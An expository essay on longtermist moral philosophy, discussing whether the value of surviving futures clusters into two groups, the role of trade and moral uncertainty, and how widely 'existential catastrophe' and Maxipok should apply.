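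The claim is that, among the ways a surviving civilisation might use its resources, ordinary good uses average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as top uses. Top uses are those at least 90% as efficient as the very best. Ordinary good uses have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. For example, if top uses average a million units of value per joule, ordinary good uses must average less than a thousand.

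The comparison has to be with likely uses rather than all possible ones. Almost no arrangement of a heap of metal makes a working car, but that does not make a car manufacturer unlikely to produce one.

Some evidence supports a very wide range, at least if value consists of good experiences. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect Russell of exaggerating, and the survey's ratio of two is far smaller than a thousand.

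On the other hand, sensations usually grow much more slowly than their causes. Each doubling of a light's physical intensity adds about the same amount to its perceived brightness, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works similarly. But this could hold only within each kind of experience, not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

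MacAskill and Assadi also pose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that are neutral on balance. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times better than the best moments of your life.

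But people may be unable to imagine the best experiences. Evolution would have favored making pain stronger than joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. A mind designed for happiness might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic. A few months earlier, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought it likely that a few uses of resources are far better than almost all others, just as a few cities and fortunes are far larger than the rest.

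Even if the claim is true, surviving futures still differ by degree when different groups divide the universe, because a future's value depends on how much of the universe the makers of valorium own. One reader replied that this changes if there are enough groups. If a million owners have equal shares, and each independently has a 10% chance of making valorium, almost every surviving future gets very close to 10% of the possible value. The only thing left to influence is then whether anyone survives to divide the universe.

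This reply works only if the owners are numerous and independent, and each owner's 10% chance can't be changed. In Trammell and Patel's automated economy, a few patient investors end up owning nearly everything. Owners who take advice from the same AI models may also make the same mistakes. If a change in education or in those models raised every owner's chance from 10% to 11%, the whole future would be a tenth better.

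### What uncertainty does to the two clusters

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best things are than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi think this ignorance itself counts against Dichotomy.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. The future is worth either 0 or 100 under the first, and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 under the second. The chance of a value between 10 and 90 is zero under the first theory and 80% under the second, so it is 40% overall. The combined distribution therefore does not have two separate clusters.

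The result changes if the stakes are much higher in the first theory. If its good futures are worth 100,000 instead of 100, every future the second theory allows falls in the bottom thousandth of the scale. On that scale, futures form two clusters again, even though the person is only half convinced that they do.

It therefore matters whether the theories that support Dichotomy also make the best futures much better. MacAskill and Assadi find no good reason to think convergence does. For a ceiling, they try five ways of measuring different moral theories on one scale, and none makes the best future with a ceiling better than the best future without one.

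Valorium is the difficult case, because two of those five methods do raise the stakes if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill had used similar reasoning to argue that if we are unsure whether value is so concentrated, then it is in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning favors ever more extreme theories. If a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better outweighs one on which they are ten times better, a theory with a ratio of a hundred thousand outweighs both, unless we are at least a hundred times less confident in it. A theory with a ratio of ten billion then outweighs that one, and so on, so the expected value of the best use has no finite limit.

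This is a good reason to distrust the method of comparison, but it does not show that the stakes are equal. The argument from uncertainty is therefore weakest against the third defence.

### Could trade bring most futures close to the best?

Even if a great future is a narrow target and most people don't aim at it, trade might bring them close to it. Nearly every surviving future in which people could bargain would then belong in the high cluster, which would make something like Dichotomy plausible again.

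*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that agents with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Groups in space could benefit from compromise because they want different things. Some might want only habitable planets or nearby stars, while others don't care where their stars are. Some might want resources soon, while others are willing to wait. Forethought thinks advanced AI could make such bargains much easier by finding them and guaranteeing that both sides keep the agreement.

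Groups whose wants are never satisfied have less to trade, even when their aims look alike. If Annie and Bob both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, no act of worship satisfies both, and each would rather keep their own resources. Either could trade more easily with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment, so agreement on general principles can make a bargain harder.

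AI may divide people in this way. The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human with people who hope for worthy successors very different from us. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe. They could divide the stars between them if each cared only about its own territory, but not if some of them saw a galaxy run by AI as an empty waste even outside their own territory.

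What trade achieves also depends on whether groups can use threats to extort one another. Forethought gives rough verdicts on whether the future would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve:

| What the correct moral view is like | If people carry out a few threats | If nobody can make such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and one subtracts bad from good before applying it | Likely, unless bad things weigh very heavily | Likely |
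| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling | Unlikely, unless the same resources can serve several groups' aims | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Trade therefore most helps people whose wants take few resources to satisfy. If value has no ceiling, the result depends mainly on how many resources people with the right view own before they start trading. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has that view. A majority could also ban something it doesn't care for but a minority values enormously. Because these obstacles depend on laws and ownership, trajectory changes can still influence a great deal even when people trade.

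In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought a surviving future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He raised this to nearly 10% when he first met the arguments about convergence and trade, and settled on 5% to 10% after studying them. These are personal judgements, but they show that he sees much room for improvement. If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 16%. This calculation doesn't show which would be easier to do.

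### When a worse future counts as a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose a version of Dichotomy so strong that it was implausible from the start, and he doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. He prefers the weaker claim that most possible lock-ins with predictable long-term effects that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would be without them, and so would be existential catastrophes. He allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that will use it well and one that won't, but thinks the claim could still guide many decisions.

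A simple model from *No Easy Eutopia* gives this some support. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One low factor is then enough to make the total value low. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth only 0.03. The average future is also worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. About 92% are worth less than a tenth of the maximum.

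But in this model, most futures are near the bottom of the range, with fewer at each higher level and no second cluster at the top. Futures worth less than a tenth of the maximum contain about half of the total expected value, so treating them as worthless is a serious error. Raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a future 20% better, whatever the other four are.

Calling all of these futures catastrophes would also lead people who follow Maxipok to make odd choices. Suppose one policy would raise the future's value from 0.02 to 0.08 and another would raise it from 0.09 to 0.11. They would choose the second because only it crosses the line at 0.10, even though the first adds three times as much value.

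Cotton-Barratt's use of the term is defensible by itself. A permanent loss of 90% is drastic by any ordinary standard, and it meets the stricter of the two thresholds Greaves found reasonable. But this use is somewhat wider than the common one. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that people often use "existential catastrophe" for anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value, and 8% of an astronomical amount is not near zero.

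The baseline for measuring the loss matters more. If surviving futures without a lock-in achieve 80% of the best possible value on average, a lock-in that achieves 4% destroys 95% of the expected value. If they achieve only 8%, the middle of MacAskill's range, the same lock-in destroys half, too little to count as a catastrophe at the 90% threshold. Showing that most bad lock-ins are existential catastrophes therefore requires fairly optimistic assumptions about what happens without them.

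If the weaker claim is right, Maxipok still works as a rule of thumb, but it covers much more than extinction and AI takeover. People who follow it would also have to work on the rights of digital minds, the division of space and the values that AI systems enforce. MacAskill and Assadi want to include the same issues among their "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

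MacAskill also has a practical reason for working on the wider issues now. In the symposium, he estimated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, based on the value the US government puts on a life. He expects people to spend more on preventing such disasters as the dangers become clearer, but he thinks hardly anyone will pay to improve how distant stars are used. Tremlett, who ran the debate, doubted the $1 trillion figure because officials designed the value of a life for choosing between ordinary safety measures.

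Some of the most important changes to the long-run future would not involve an existential catastrophe. In Strong World Government, the world permanently loses 5% of its value, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe under any reasonable threshold. In Cotton-Barratt's even split of the universe, the future keeps about half its value. Moving the border to give the better civilisation 51% would add 1% of everything the universe could be worth, without making an existential catastrophe any less likely.
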